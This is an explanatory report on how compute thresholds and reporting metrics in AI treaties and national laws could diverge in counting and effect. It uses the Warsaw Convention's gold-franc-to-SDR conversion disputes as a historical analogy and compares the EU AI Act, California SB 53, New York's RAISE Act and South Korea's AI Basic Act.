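# Harmonising AI thresholds and reporting metrics across international agreements and national laws

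## What thresholds and reporting metrics do in an international agreement

Many international agreements tie a legal duty to a number. An air-transport treaty caps what a carrier owes for lost baggage, and an arms-control treaty forbids test explosions above a stated yield. A number lets officials in different countries decide the same case the same way without first agreeing on what is fair or dangerous. Governments are now discussing such agreements for artificial intelligence (AI), and the number that comes up most often is the amount of computation a developer uses to train a model. Countries that adopt the same number will get consistent results only if they also measure the same way, and each country measures under its own national law.

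### The parts of a reporting duty

A hypothetical treaty has one working clause, which requires every party to make developers report any AI model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (a one followed by 25 zeros). The *metric* is the quantity on which the duty depends, here the computation used in training. The *unit* is the measure in which the parties express that quantity, here single arithmetic operations. The *threshold* is the value at which the duty begins, here 10²⁵. A *counting rule* sets out which operations go into the total and how developers estimate them. This clause has no counting rule, which causes many of its problems. A *reference value* is an agreed figure that all parties use to convert or compare measurements. For instance, the treaty might fix a standard hourly output for each type of chip, so that a developer's chip-hours convert to the same number of operations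 in every country.

An AI model is mostly a very large collection of numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer runs data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the parameters, using additions and multiplications. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, define training compute as the total number of operations in the whole training process. Most of these operations today are floating-point operations (FLOP), which are arithmetic on numbers stored in a format whose decimal point can move, so the computer can handle very large and very small values.

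FLOP/s measures how many operations a machine performs per second, while FLOP measures the total number it has performed. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. Over a week, that comes to about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP at that speed would take about 53,000 chips running for a week, or about a thousand running for a year. In practice it takes more, because chips spend part of a training run waiting for data and rarely sustain their top speed.

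A developer can also estimate the total from the number of parameters and the amount of training data. The usual approximation is six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data: two to run the token through the model and four to work out the corrections. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just short of the imaginary threshold.

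### Why laws start with compute

Compute is useful as a threshold metric largely because a developer can estimate it before training begins. Developers can test a model's capabilities only once it exists, and count its users only after release. Heim and Koessler add that a company renting out the chips can check the total without seeing anything proprietary, and that a high threshold spares small firms because training costs rise with compute. The link between compute and danger is less direct. It depends on scaling laws, the observed regularity that models make fewer prediction errors as training compute grows. Fewer errors tend to go with greater capabilities, which can do more harm if misused.

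Other measures are worse than compute as a first test. In a review of proposals, *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) found that some researchers want to add parameter counts, training data or expected capabilities. Parameter counts mostly track compute and are harder to monitor, there is no standard way to measure data quality, and capabilities are hard to predict.

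There are still serious objections to using compute. Scaling laws are observed regularities that may not continue to hold, and the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute thresholds may quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler accept much of this. Better algorithms steadily reduce the computation needed for a given ability, some small models are dangerous and some large ones harmless, and work done after the main training run can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. They propose using compute only to identify models that deserve a closer look, then using evaluations of each model to decide what its developer must do about the risks. This seems reasonable for a reporting duty, since a harmless model above the threshold only means some paperwork for its developer. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is a more serious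 mistake, which compute alone cannot prevent.

### How a treaty reaches national law

A treaty binds states, and several steps separate it from the national law that developers must follow. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first binding international treaty on AI, has completed only some of these steps. It opened for signature in September 2024. As the Hungarian news site Portfolio explains in *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a signature expresses support for a treaty but does not make the signatory a party. However, article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires a signatory to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

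Ratification is the formal consent to be bound, and it usually requires domestic approval first. The EU signed the convention on the first day. The European Parliament later consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Council of Europe (2026) recorded the EU's ratification twenty months after the signature, on 15 May 2026. North Macedonia signed the same month. According to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*, it still had to analyse the convention and align its law with it before it could ratify.

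A party that ratifies the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* is not bound by it until enough others have ratified. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and enters into force on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and one ratification, the EU's. Even if four more signatories had ratified the next day, the convention could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027, so in December 2026 it is not in force for anyone.

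Once a treaty is in force for a state, the state's constitution determines how it takes effect in domestic law. A treaty provision is *self-executing* if courts and agencies can apply it directly, without further legislation. In the Netherlands, treaty provisions whose content can bind everyone are self-executing once published. In the United Kingdom, a treaty changes domestic law only through an Act of Parliament. American courts apply only some treaty provisions directly. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court declined to enforce a treaty obligation that Congress had not implemented by statute. A duty to report AI models would almost certainly need an implementing statute in every country, because each state would have to name the agency that receives the reports and set the penalty for failing to report.

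Such statutes do more than copy the treaty. In March 2026, Ukraine's parliament passed a law on accession to the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, but it could take effect only with a second law amending the criminal code, which parliament did not pass until 10 November. According to Infokava's *Ukraine joins the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention* (2026), the second law clarifies who counts as a foreign public official and how companies are liable, details that determine whom the law covers.

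Agencies make delegated rules, which rank below statutes, under powers from the legislature or the head of government. These rules are a natural place to set AI thresholds. Scholefield and colleagues cite three instruments that left revision of the compute threshold to officials. The EU's AI Act gave the task to the AI Office in Brussels, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (since revoked) to the Secretary of Commerce, and California's SB 1047 (a bill the governor vetoed) to a state agency. A party could thus ratify a threshold and later let an official change the national figure without a vote in parliament and, unless the treaty required it, without notifying the other parties.

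### Four places where parties can part

Suppose two states, A and B, have ratified the imaginary clause, and the developer of the 100-billion-parameter model is accountable to both.

The statutes of A and B may use different units. A's counts floating-point operations, while B's counts operations of any kind. Heim and Koessler prefer the wider wording because training could move to integer (whole-number) arithmetic. If a developer made that move for part of a run, the total counted would fall under A's statute but not under B's. A worse mistake would be to use FLOP/s, which measures operations per second, where the treaty uses FLOP, the total number of operations. Executive Order 14110 had a separate reporting duty for computing clusters above a certain capacity per second. A rule like that applies to the owner of the machines, whether or not the owner ever trains a model on them.

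The counting rule leaves more room for states to differ. Suppose the main training run, or pre-training, took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. State A counts only pre-training, while state B also counts fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to particular tasks or makes it follow instructions. Heim and Koessler estimate that fine-tuning typically takes around 1% of pre-training compute, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. At 1%, the model stays below the threshold in both states. At 14%, the total is 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer must report in B but not in A.

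Rule-makers and their advisers disagree on this point. A recital of the EU's AI Act favours counting fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, while Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They also think the exact method matters little, because the compute behind the largest models grows about fourfold a year, which makes 14% roughly five weeks' growth. That is reasonable for a regulator watching the whole field, but not much help to a developer just under the threshold. The percentages date from 2024, and developers have since used far more compute for reinforcement learning after pre-training, so the gap between the two counts is probably wider now.

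The reported total also depends on how developers estimate it, and Heim and Koessler found no standard method. Suppose A lets the developer multiply chip-hours by the chips' top speed, but the chips ran at only 40% of that speed. The estimate for the same pre-training run is then 2.25 × 10²⁵, more than twice the threshold.

The phrase "any AI model trained" also leaves unclear what triggers the duty. Lawyers and engineers don't agree on where a model ends and the larger system built around it begins, and the clause doesn't specify whether a fine-tuned version is a new model or when the duty starts. Executive Order 14110 covered even planned training runs. If A follows that approach and B waits for release, A may learn of a model a year before B does, and B may never learn of it if the developer keeps it for internal use.

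Finally, the parties can agree on every measurement and still attach different consequences to the result. Under the EU's AI Act, a model above the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk unless the provider shows otherwise, and the provider must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The executive order, which had a higher threshold, mainly required companies to tell the government what they were building, how they protected it and what their safety tests had found. In the imaginary treaty, A might ask for a one-page notice while B treats the report as the first step towards a licence. Both would comply because both make developers report, but B would learn very little from a report filed in A.

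### The international AI texts in December 2026

No international AI text agreed by December 2026 sets a shared numerical threshold, for compute or for anything else.

The Council of Europe convention covers AI systems from design to decommissioning and takes what CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) calls a risk-based approach, but it sets no numerical threshold for risk. Parties can also choose how to deal with private companies, and the first declarations, listed in the Dutch Treaty Database, differ. Norway undertakes to apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors, Ukraine promises "other appropriate measures", and the EU will act through its AI Act. The EU will therefore implement the convention partly through a statute with a compute threshold, and that threshold binds no other party. North Macedonia's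 justice minister, Igor Filkov, praised the convention's flexibility when his country signed. The lawyer Mujib Jimoh, whose analysis Portfolio reports, calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it is binding in form but has so far served mostly as a signal.

The other texts are not treaties. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies accepted at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, each company agreed to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable, so there are as many thresholds as companies.

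In September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a statement with 22 signatories. The signatories want governments to share reports of serious safety incidents. They also ask UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The statement refers to model capabilities as a metric but gives no unit, value or counting rule for them. Hindustan Times (2026) noted that the statement is not binding, that it leaves the technical thresholds for later negotiation, and that the United States, China, Britain and France had not signed it. In the same week President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger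 oversight of AI*).

UN Secretary-General António Guterres immediately backed the proposal for an institution (WAM, *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models*, 2026). On 23 November he went further, calling on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Countries have yet to negotiate any numbers the framework would include.

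The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, goes furthest on reporting. Its signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of model evaluations in standard formats, collect them in a public repository and strengthen the notification of serious incidents, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Standard formats, if written, would deal with part of the counting problem. But the declaration is voluntary, and The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) found that it contains no deadlines or common risk limits. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* counts six governments and ten companies as signatories, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, but not Google, Meta or the American and Chinese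 governments. Global News's *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* also lists Japan. After the meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

Researchers and campaigners have been more willing to name figures. Among the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would start regulating at 10²¹ FLOP, Tolga Bilge at 10²³, Robert Trager and colleagues at 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI at 10²⁵. Bilge would also ban models above 2.5 × 10²⁵. The highest starting point is 10,000 times the lowest. Six A100 chips running at full speed would pass Miotti and Wasil's figure within a week, while passing PauseAI's in the same time would take about 53,000 chips.

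## When some states change the unit: the gold franc and the Special Drawing Right

No AI agreement has yet set a number that its parties could measure differently, but air transport had such a number for decades. The Warsaw Convention of 1929 limited what an airline owed for lost or damaged cargo to 250 gold francs per kilogram. In the 1970s governments stopped setting an official price for gold, so the parties no longer had a common way to work out what 250 gold francs was worth. Some switched to the Special Drawing Right (SDR), the International Monetary Fund (IMF) unit of account, whose value is based on a basket of currencies. Others kept using gold, or a figure in their own currency that an official had earlier calculated from it. As a result, courts applying the same treaty limit to the same lost parcel could reach amounts that differed several times over.

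### Why the treaty used gold

Article 22 defined its franc as 65.5 milligrams of gold, nine-tenths pure. The French franc had that gold content in 1929, but the definition did not depend on French law. According to the conference minutes, which Justice John Paul Stevens discussed in his dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trans World Airlines v. Franklin Mint* (1984), the Swiss delegate had objected that France could change its franc by statute and so change the limit for everyone. The French delegate thought the precaution unnecessary for a convention "drawn for a few years", but agreed to it. Airlines' figures for 1928 put the average declared value of cargo at about 130 francs per kilogram. France proposed a limit of 100, Germany proposed 250, and the conference adopted the German figure.

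Other transport treaties used gold for the same reason. *Gold Franc*, a 1977 paper by the British transport official Bristow, describes gold as the best guarantee that courts in different countries would award sums of uniform value, with steadier purchasing power than any currency had. The name "gold franc" could still mislead, because the air and sea treaties used a franc of 65.5 milligrams, while those for road, rail and inland navigation used one of 10/31 of a gram, nearly five times as heavy.

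Article 22 let parties convert the limit into national currency "in round figures" but gave no conversion rate. This caused no trouble while governments fixed the price of gold. In the United States, the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), which supervised airlines' published terms, converted the limit to $7.50 per pound of cargo when gold was $35 an ounce. Congress approved an official price of $38 in 1972 and $42.22 in 1973, and the CAB raised the limit to $8.16 and then $9.07. But since 1968 central banks had traded gold with each other at the official price while everyone else traded at the market price. An IMF agreement abolished the official price on 1 April 1978. Congress had put the agreement into effect by repealing the US gold-price statute.

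### The amendment that stalled

The parties to the convention anticipated the problem. At a conference in Montreal in September 1975, they adopted four protocols, or amending treaties, that replaced gold francs with SDR. McGilchrist, in *Four New Protocols to the Warsaw Convention*, explains that there were four because not all states had accepted the same underlying texts. Some had accepted only the 1929 convention, and others a version amended at The Hague in 1955. A single instrument would have forced the delegates to resolve these differences in the little time they had. The fourth protocol, which dealt with cargo, set the limit at 17 SDR per kilogram.

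The figure of 17 came from the old official value of gold. The IMF originally defined the SDR as one thirty-fifth of an ounce of gold, or 0.889 grams, and fifteen gold francs contain 0.884 grams of pure gold, so one SDR was worth about fifteen francs. At that ratio, 250 francs make 16.7 SDR, which rounds to 17. The delegates used this ratio although gold already sold for far more on the open market.

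The protocols also let some states keep using gold as the unit. A state outside the IMF whose law did not permit the use of SDR could express the limits in a "monetary unit" with the same gold content as the old franc, and convert it according to its own law. The clause did not forbid converting at the market price of gold, which could make the state's limit many times 17 SDR. Some later transport treaties contain the same option but require the converted sum to have, as far as possible, the same real value as the SDR amount.

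The fourth protocol needed thirty ratifications. On 8 March 1983, the US Senate voted 50 to 42 for ratification, twelve votes short of the required two-thirds majority. *Living with an Archaic Treaty* (Hastings, 1996) traces the resistance to parts of the package other than the unit. The protocols would have made the limits on passengers' injury claims almost unbreakable, even where an airline had been reckless, and the American plan for extra compensation meant a surcharge on every ticket. Senators also worried about the effect on safety. These disputes delayed the change of unit, which almost nobody opposed. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, the fourth protocol took effect for its first parties on 14 June 1998, nearly 23 years after the conference.

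### One cargo, four limits

In March 1979 the Franklin Mint, an American company, gave TWA four packages of coins and similar collectors' items, weighing 714 pounds, to fly from Philadelphia to London. The company could have raised the limit on TWA's liability if it had declared a special value and paid an extra fee, but it did not. TWA lost the packages, and Franklin Mint sued for $250,000. TWA admitted responsibility, so the only dispute was about the limit.

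The limit is 250 francs per kilogram of cargo, and each franc is 65.5 milligrams of gold that is nine-tenths pure. So 250 francs weigh 16.375 grams and contain 14.74 grams of pure gold, which is 0.474 troy ounces at 31.1 grams to the ounce. The cargo weighed 323.9 kilograms, so the limit for the whole shipment was about 153.5 ounces. The lawyers offered four ways to convert that into dollars.

| Method | Rate | Limit per kilogram | Limit on the whole cargo |
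|---|---|---|---|
| Last official gold price | $42.22 an ounce | $20.00 | $6,475.98 |
| SDR | 17 SDR at $1.28626 each | $21.87 | about $7,080 |
| Market price of gold | $182 an ounce | $86.24 | about $27,900 |
| Current French franc | 250 francs at the day's exchange rate | 250 francs | about 81,000 francs |

The first figure is 714 pounds multiplied by the CAB's $9.07 per pound. The market figure uses the gold price on 31 March 1978, the last day of the official price. The limit on this cargo would have been much higher between January and April 1980, at about $75,000 to $130,000, because gold then ranged from about $490 to $850 an ounce.

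Specialists got this arithmetic wrong. In *Franklin Mint Corporation v. Trans World Airlines, Inc* (1982), the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit put the highest of the four results at over $400,000, which would require a gold price of about $2,600 an ounce. In *Conversion of the Gold Monetary Unit into Money of Payment*, the Italian maritime lawyer Berlingieri gave the 1988 market value of 250 gold francs as $6,046. He had multiplied a weight in grams by a price per ounce, and the correct figure is about $194.

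Courts had adopted each method. The argument for the market price is that the drafters promised a weight of gold so that awards would keep their value, and that gold has one price worldwide. The leading decision is *SS Pharmaceutical v. Qantas*, from New South Wales. *Articles 22 and 25 of the Warsaw Convention*, a note on the case, recounts that Qantas left a consignment of drug capsules on the tarmac at Sydney for about nine hours in the rain, in cartons stencilled with an umbrella. Chief Judge Rogers found the airline reckless, which removed the limit, but he still considered how to convert it. He rejected the French franc because the drafters had rejected it, and he rejected the last official price of gold, comparing it to a Roman coin. He thought the SDR the most satisfactory unit but declined to use it because the Australian government was still considering the change. He therefore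 adopted the market price, though he called it "destructive of stability". Courts in Athens and Bangalore had reached the same result.

Supporters of the last official price argued that it was stable and that the CAB, the agency in charge, had chosen it. The obvious objection is that Congress had repealed it. The trial judge in *Franklin Mint* found the arguments for the SDR the most persuasive of the four but followed the CAB. A Spanish court of appeal in Valencia also used the last official price.

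The SDR came closest to what the drafters had wanted from gold, a fairly stable international value outside the control of any one government. In *Kislinger v. Austrian Airtransport* (1983) a Viennese appeal court adopted it without waiting for the Montreal protocols, and the Dutch Supreme Court had done much the same in 1981. But the convention does not mention the SDR, so a court that used it was in effect applying an amendment not yet law.

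There were few arguments for using the current French franc, except that Article 22 contains the word "franc" and the exchange rate is easy to look up. The Paris court of appeal used the current franc in *Chamie v. Egyptair* in 1980. France's highest civil court reversed that decision in 1983, and by 1989 the Paris court was using the SDR.

The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit thought the objections to all four methods were devastating. The CAB had rejected the SDR because the Senate had not approved it, yet kept using a gold price that Congress had abolished. The court attributed this position to the "law of inertia". It decided that choosing a new unit was up to the treaty's parties or Congress. It let the $6,475.98 stand for this cargo, but held that American courts could enforce no limit on losses from 60 days after the ruling took effect.

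### Purpose and practice against the text

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the declaration by eight votes to one and upheld the $9.07 limit. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote for the majority that neither Congress nor the president had renounced the convention, so its limit was still law. Congress had assigned the CAB to convert that limit, and the CAB's figure was valid unless it conflicted with a statute or the convention.

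To decide whether it conflicted, the majority looked at the limit's purposes. Any conversion would provide some limit. A fixed dollar figure was stable and predictable, unlike the market price of gold, and $9.07 a pound was close to the 17 SDR that other countries were adopting. The hardest purpose to satisfy was keeping pace with the value of cargo, and here the majority relied on how the parties had behaved. They had let the limit lose value for decades. The limit for a lost 44-pound suitcase was $330 in 1934 and $400 in 1974, when it took $1,215 to buy what $330 had bought in 1934. No government had insisted on the market price of gold during those years.

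Stevens answered that the treaty sets the limit in gold. The drafters had considered and rejected a national currency, and a court only had to look up the market price of gold. He added that Article 23 cancels any term that sets a limit below the convention's, and a fixed dollar figure fell below that limit as soon as the gold price rose. He noted that, by the majority's own account, the market price of gold gave a single rate in every country and failed to serve only one of the convention's purposes, stability. If the limit had become unworkable, the parties could amend it. The airlines had asked the Senate for that and failed, and Stevens objected that the Court was now giving them what they had lost there.

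Stevens has the stronger argument on the wording, and the majority's account of practice is also flawed. The majority states in a footnote that the official price was "uniformly accepted" for converting the limit in the decade to 1978. But Hastings lists two judgments that used the market price, one from Athens in 1974 and one from Buenos Aires in 1976, and Franklin Mint's lawyers had cited both to the Court. The best evidence for the majority is the figure of 17 SDR, which the parties reached by converting the gold franc at its official value when they met to replace it in 1975. This suggests that governments, if not every court, had never meant the limit to follow the market price.

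The majority's solution kept American awards close to those in countries that had switched to the SDR, within about 9% on the Franklin Mint cargo, but it could do so only while the dollar held steady against the SDR. O'Connor conceded that the CAB might have to adjust the dollar figure from time to time, but the ruling did not require it to.

### Figures that officials froze

Other governments had fixed amounts in their own currencies, and some did not update them. Britain set the cargo limit at £13.63 per kilogram in 1986 and New Zealand set it at NZ$33.75 in 1984. Both figures were still in use when Hastings wrote in 1996. New Zealand's order gave no method. Britain's had a note saying that officials had used "the SDR value of a gold franc", which Hastings took to mean the market value of gold expressed in SDR. But £13.63 is too low for that. In July 1988, on the prices Berlingieri quotes,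 250 francs of gold cost about $194 on the market, while 17 SDR came to about $22, so the British figure must have been based on the 17 SDR. The British had evidently switched to the SDR and then frozen the result, so their limit lost the SDR's main advantage, which is daily revaluation.

An extreme case came from Fiji. In 1969, while Fiji was still a colony, its governor issued an order with a table for converting gold francs into Fiji currency, and no later government replaced it. When a domestic flight crashed in 1999, killing Michael Houng-Lee, the limit on his widow's claim was 875,000 gold francs. The table converted that to F$48,369. At the market price of gold, it was about F$1.5 million, roughly thirty times as much. In *Air Fiji Ltd v Houng-Lee* (2005), the Court of Appeal of Fiji called the table obsolete and the result unjust, but upheld the table by two votes to one because the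 governor had made the order validly, no court anywhere had disregarded such an order, and airlines and insurers relied on such orders in countries from Belize to Malaysia.

The two cases also involved slightly different texts of the convention. The version amended at The Hague, which Fiji applied, tells courts to convert the limit by the gold value of the currency "at the date of the judgment". The 1929 text in *Franklin Mint* has no such phrase. Justice Tompkins of the Court of Appeal of Fiji, dissenting, thought the phrase decisive, since an official in 1969 could not have converted anything at the date of a judgment in the 2000s. The majority read it as allowing a conversion made earlier to be used on that date. That reading is strained, but Tompkins admitted that his own might make it impossible to write a valid table at all. Governments could avoid the problem, as Hastings had suggested,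 by prescribing the method of conversion and letting courts look up the rate on the day.

### Acting before the amendment is in force

States diverged in two ways, and each needs a different remedy. In the first, a state acts on an amendment before it is in force. Sweden adopted the SDR by statute in 1978, followed by South Africa in 1979, Britain in 1980, and Canada and Italy in 1983. All five were still parties to a treaty that set the limit in gold.

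Italy's courts had generally been converting at the market price of gold, so the move to 17 SDR cut the limit by almost nine-tenths at 1988 prices. A tribunal in Genoa asked the Constitutional Court to strike the statute down. According to Berlingieri, the court accepted in 1989 that the statute had brought a "drastic reduction" but found it reasonable because several states, including Italy, had ratified the protocol. Shippers could also still declare a higher value.

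Other states began switching to the SDR and then stopped. New Zealand enacted the Montreal protocols in August 1990, to take effect on 1 September, but on 31 August it passed a second act that postponed them indefinitely. In 1991 Australia told its courts to convert "all relevant SDR amounts" at the central bank's rate, but it did not bring into force the section that would have created any SDR amounts. A single country could also use two units at once. While the CAB defended its $9.07 figure, it also accepted terms from some airlines that stated their limits in SDR.

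Differences like these encourage *forum shopping*, in which a claimant sues in whichever country's courts offer the best result. The convention lets claimants choose where to sue, with options including the courts of the airline's home country and the destination. At 1988 prices, a court that used market gold would allow almost nine times as much per kilogram as one that used the SDR. Hastings thought the opportunities for forum shopping were enormous, and suspected that the frozen figures in Britain and New Zealand had led people to settle or to sue elsewhere, but he gives no count of such cases.

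Shipping had a similar dispute within a single currency. An older treaty on sea cargo limited liability to £100 and specified that this meant gold value. The CMI Database's *Rosa S* entry summarises a 1988 case in which the shipowners offered £100 in modern money for damaged goods. The cargo's owners claimed £6,630.50, the value of the gold in a hundred old pounds, and won.

### An amendment that binds only some parties

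States can also reach different results when an amendment is in force for some parties and not others, even if each state applies its obligations correctly. Under Article 40 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an amendment binds only the states that accept it. Under Article 30, if one state has accepted both versions and another only the old one, the version they share governs between them. From June 1998, therefore, a state that had joined the fourth Montreal protocol had to apply 17 SDR per kilogram to cargo flown to another member and 250 gold francs to cargo flown to a state that had joined only the earlier texts, so it had to keep both units in its law.

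Sometimes two states have no version in common. Under Article 40(5), a state that joins a treaty after its amendment becomes a party to the amended text, and also to the original text in its dealings with states that never accepted the amendment, unless it indicates otherwise. This rule did not help in *Chubb & Son, Inc. v. Asiana Airlines* (2000), decided by the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit. In 1995 Asiana lost two parcels of computer chips on the way from Seoul to San Francisco. They weighed 35.3 kilograms and were worth $583,000. At $20 per kilogram, the liability limit was $706. The United States had accepted the 1929 convention but not the Hague amendment, and South Korea had accepted the convention only as amended at The Hague.

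The trial judge assembled a treaty from the articles that the two versions shared. This kept the $706 limit but dropped a rule from the 1929 text under which an airline lost that limit if the waybill left out an agreed stop. Asiana's waybill did not mention Los Angeles. The appeal judges rejected this approach because neither country had agreed to such a hybrid, and Article 17 of the Vienna Convention allows a state to accept part of a treaty only if the treaty or the other parties permit it. Article 40(5) did not apply because South Korea, by choosing the amended text, had indicated a different intention. The two countries therefore had no treaty with each other on air cargo.

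South Korea's Supreme Court had ruled in 1986 that the two countries did share a treaty, the Hague version, which the United States had never ratified. The US government reported this ruling in the Department of Justice's 2001 brief, *Chubb and Son, Inc. v. Asiana Airlines*, and called its reasoning plainly incorrect. It agreed with the appeal court that no treaty applied, though it conceded that some commentators read the Hague text differently. It also argued that Article 40(5) of the Vienna Convention could not have settled the matter, because the rule was new when it was drafted and did not apply retroactively to a 1955 protocol. Whether the airline owed $706 or faced a claim for $583,000 depended on a question about treaty membership that the two countries' courts answered differently.

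By the time of that brief, the problem was shrinking. The fourth protocol had taken effect for the United States in March 1999, and 51 states had joined it by May 2001. The 1999 Montreal Convention put the rules in a single new text, with limits in SDR and a periodic review for inflation. But a new treaty does not replace the old one for states that do not join it. Australian law still gave effect to both the Warsaw and Montreal conventions in 2025, when the High Court of Australia's *Evans v Air Canada* repeated the principle that parties should interpret a treaty uniformly.

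### How far the case carries over to AI

An AI treaty with a compute threshold could fail in both of these ways. Like the gold franc, a count of operations depends on practices outside the treaty, here how chips do arithmetic and how developers train models. When those practices change, national agencies will probably decide what to count before the parties agree on an amendment. Courts may not correct the agencies, since judges in Washington and Suva upheld figures they knew were out of date. If the parties amend the threshold but only some of them accept the change, a state that accepts it may have to make its developers count under both the old rule and the new one to meet its obligations to all the parties.

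The comparison is weaker on conversion. Gold, the French franc and the SDR all had published prices, so Franklin Mint's lawyers could calculate the result under each, and the courts only had to choose one. Compute counts have no equivalent exchange rate. If one state counts only pre-training and another also counts fine-tuning, no fixed multiplier converts the first total into the second, because the share that fine-tuning adds varies from model to model. The rental price of an AI chip gives the cost of an hour's use, not the number of operations performed in that hour or which of them a law includes. To convert one state's figure into another's, an official would need the developer's records of the training run.

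The 9% gap between the CAB's figure and 17 SDR cost Franklin Mint about $600. The same gap in a compute count matters only for a model near the threshold, where it determines whether the developer reports at all. A shipper who found the Warsaw limit too low could declare a higher value and pay the fee, or buy insurance. A government has no similar protection when a developer doesn't report, and may not know that it needed any.

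## The compute thresholds in AI laws and how each is counted

By December 2026, the European Union, California, New York, Illinois and South Korea had all adopted laws with a compute threshold. The EU sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations. The others use 10²⁶, the figure in President Biden's revoked executive order, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes of the Illinois law. The units are similar enough to avoid the sort of trouble courts had with gold francs. The laws differ mainly in what compute a developer must count, whether its revenue matters, and what it must do once over the threshold.

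### Thresholds in force or adopted

The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose" models, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use 10²³ FLOP as a rough test of whether a model is one. The model must also be able to generate text or speech, or to turn text into images or video, so a chess program trained with 10²⁴ FLOP does not qualify. The 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for presuming systemic risk applies only to general-purpose models. A provider (the company that puts the model on the EU market) can dispute the presumption but must meet the extra duties while the Commission considers its arguments.

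The guidelines do not bind providers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it gained the power to fine providers on 2 August 2026. The Commission can also change the 10²⁵ figure by delegated act, but in September 2026 *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) still gave 10²⁵ as the figure in force.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, as rewritten by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. So does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026. All three American laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations and divide developers into two tiers. A frontier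 developer is anyone who trains, or starts to train, such a model. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and describes them as a de facto national standard.

The RAISE Act that New York enacted in December 2025 used a different test, treating a developer as large if it had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). It also covered distillation (training a small model to reproduce a large one's abilities) if the developer had spent at least $5 million on it. The 2026 amendment dropped both provisions. The amendment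 also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, the same as California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) gives the threshold as a cumulative total of at least 10²⁶ FLOP. A model must also represent the state of the art and be capable of widespread and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights, according to Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*. The ministry's notice on how developers should carry out their safety duties was still a draft on 24 August 2026, when the Business Software Alliance (2026), an industry group, asked the ministry to delay it until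 work on revising the Act was finished.

Evidence for a compute threshold in China is thin. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), reports that a framework from the Chinese standards committee TC260 has a separate tier for advanced systems near 10²⁶ FLOP. The piece doesn't quote the relevant clause or explain how compute is counted. The framework is also guidance rather than a statute.

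| Law | Threshold | Revenue test | What counts | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | None | All compute that adds to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and private synthetic data | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
| California SB 53 (in force) | More than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations | $500 million for the upper tier | Original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other material modifications | Both tiers: publish a report on each new model, report serious incidents. Upper tier: also publish and follow a safety framework, send risk summaries to the state |
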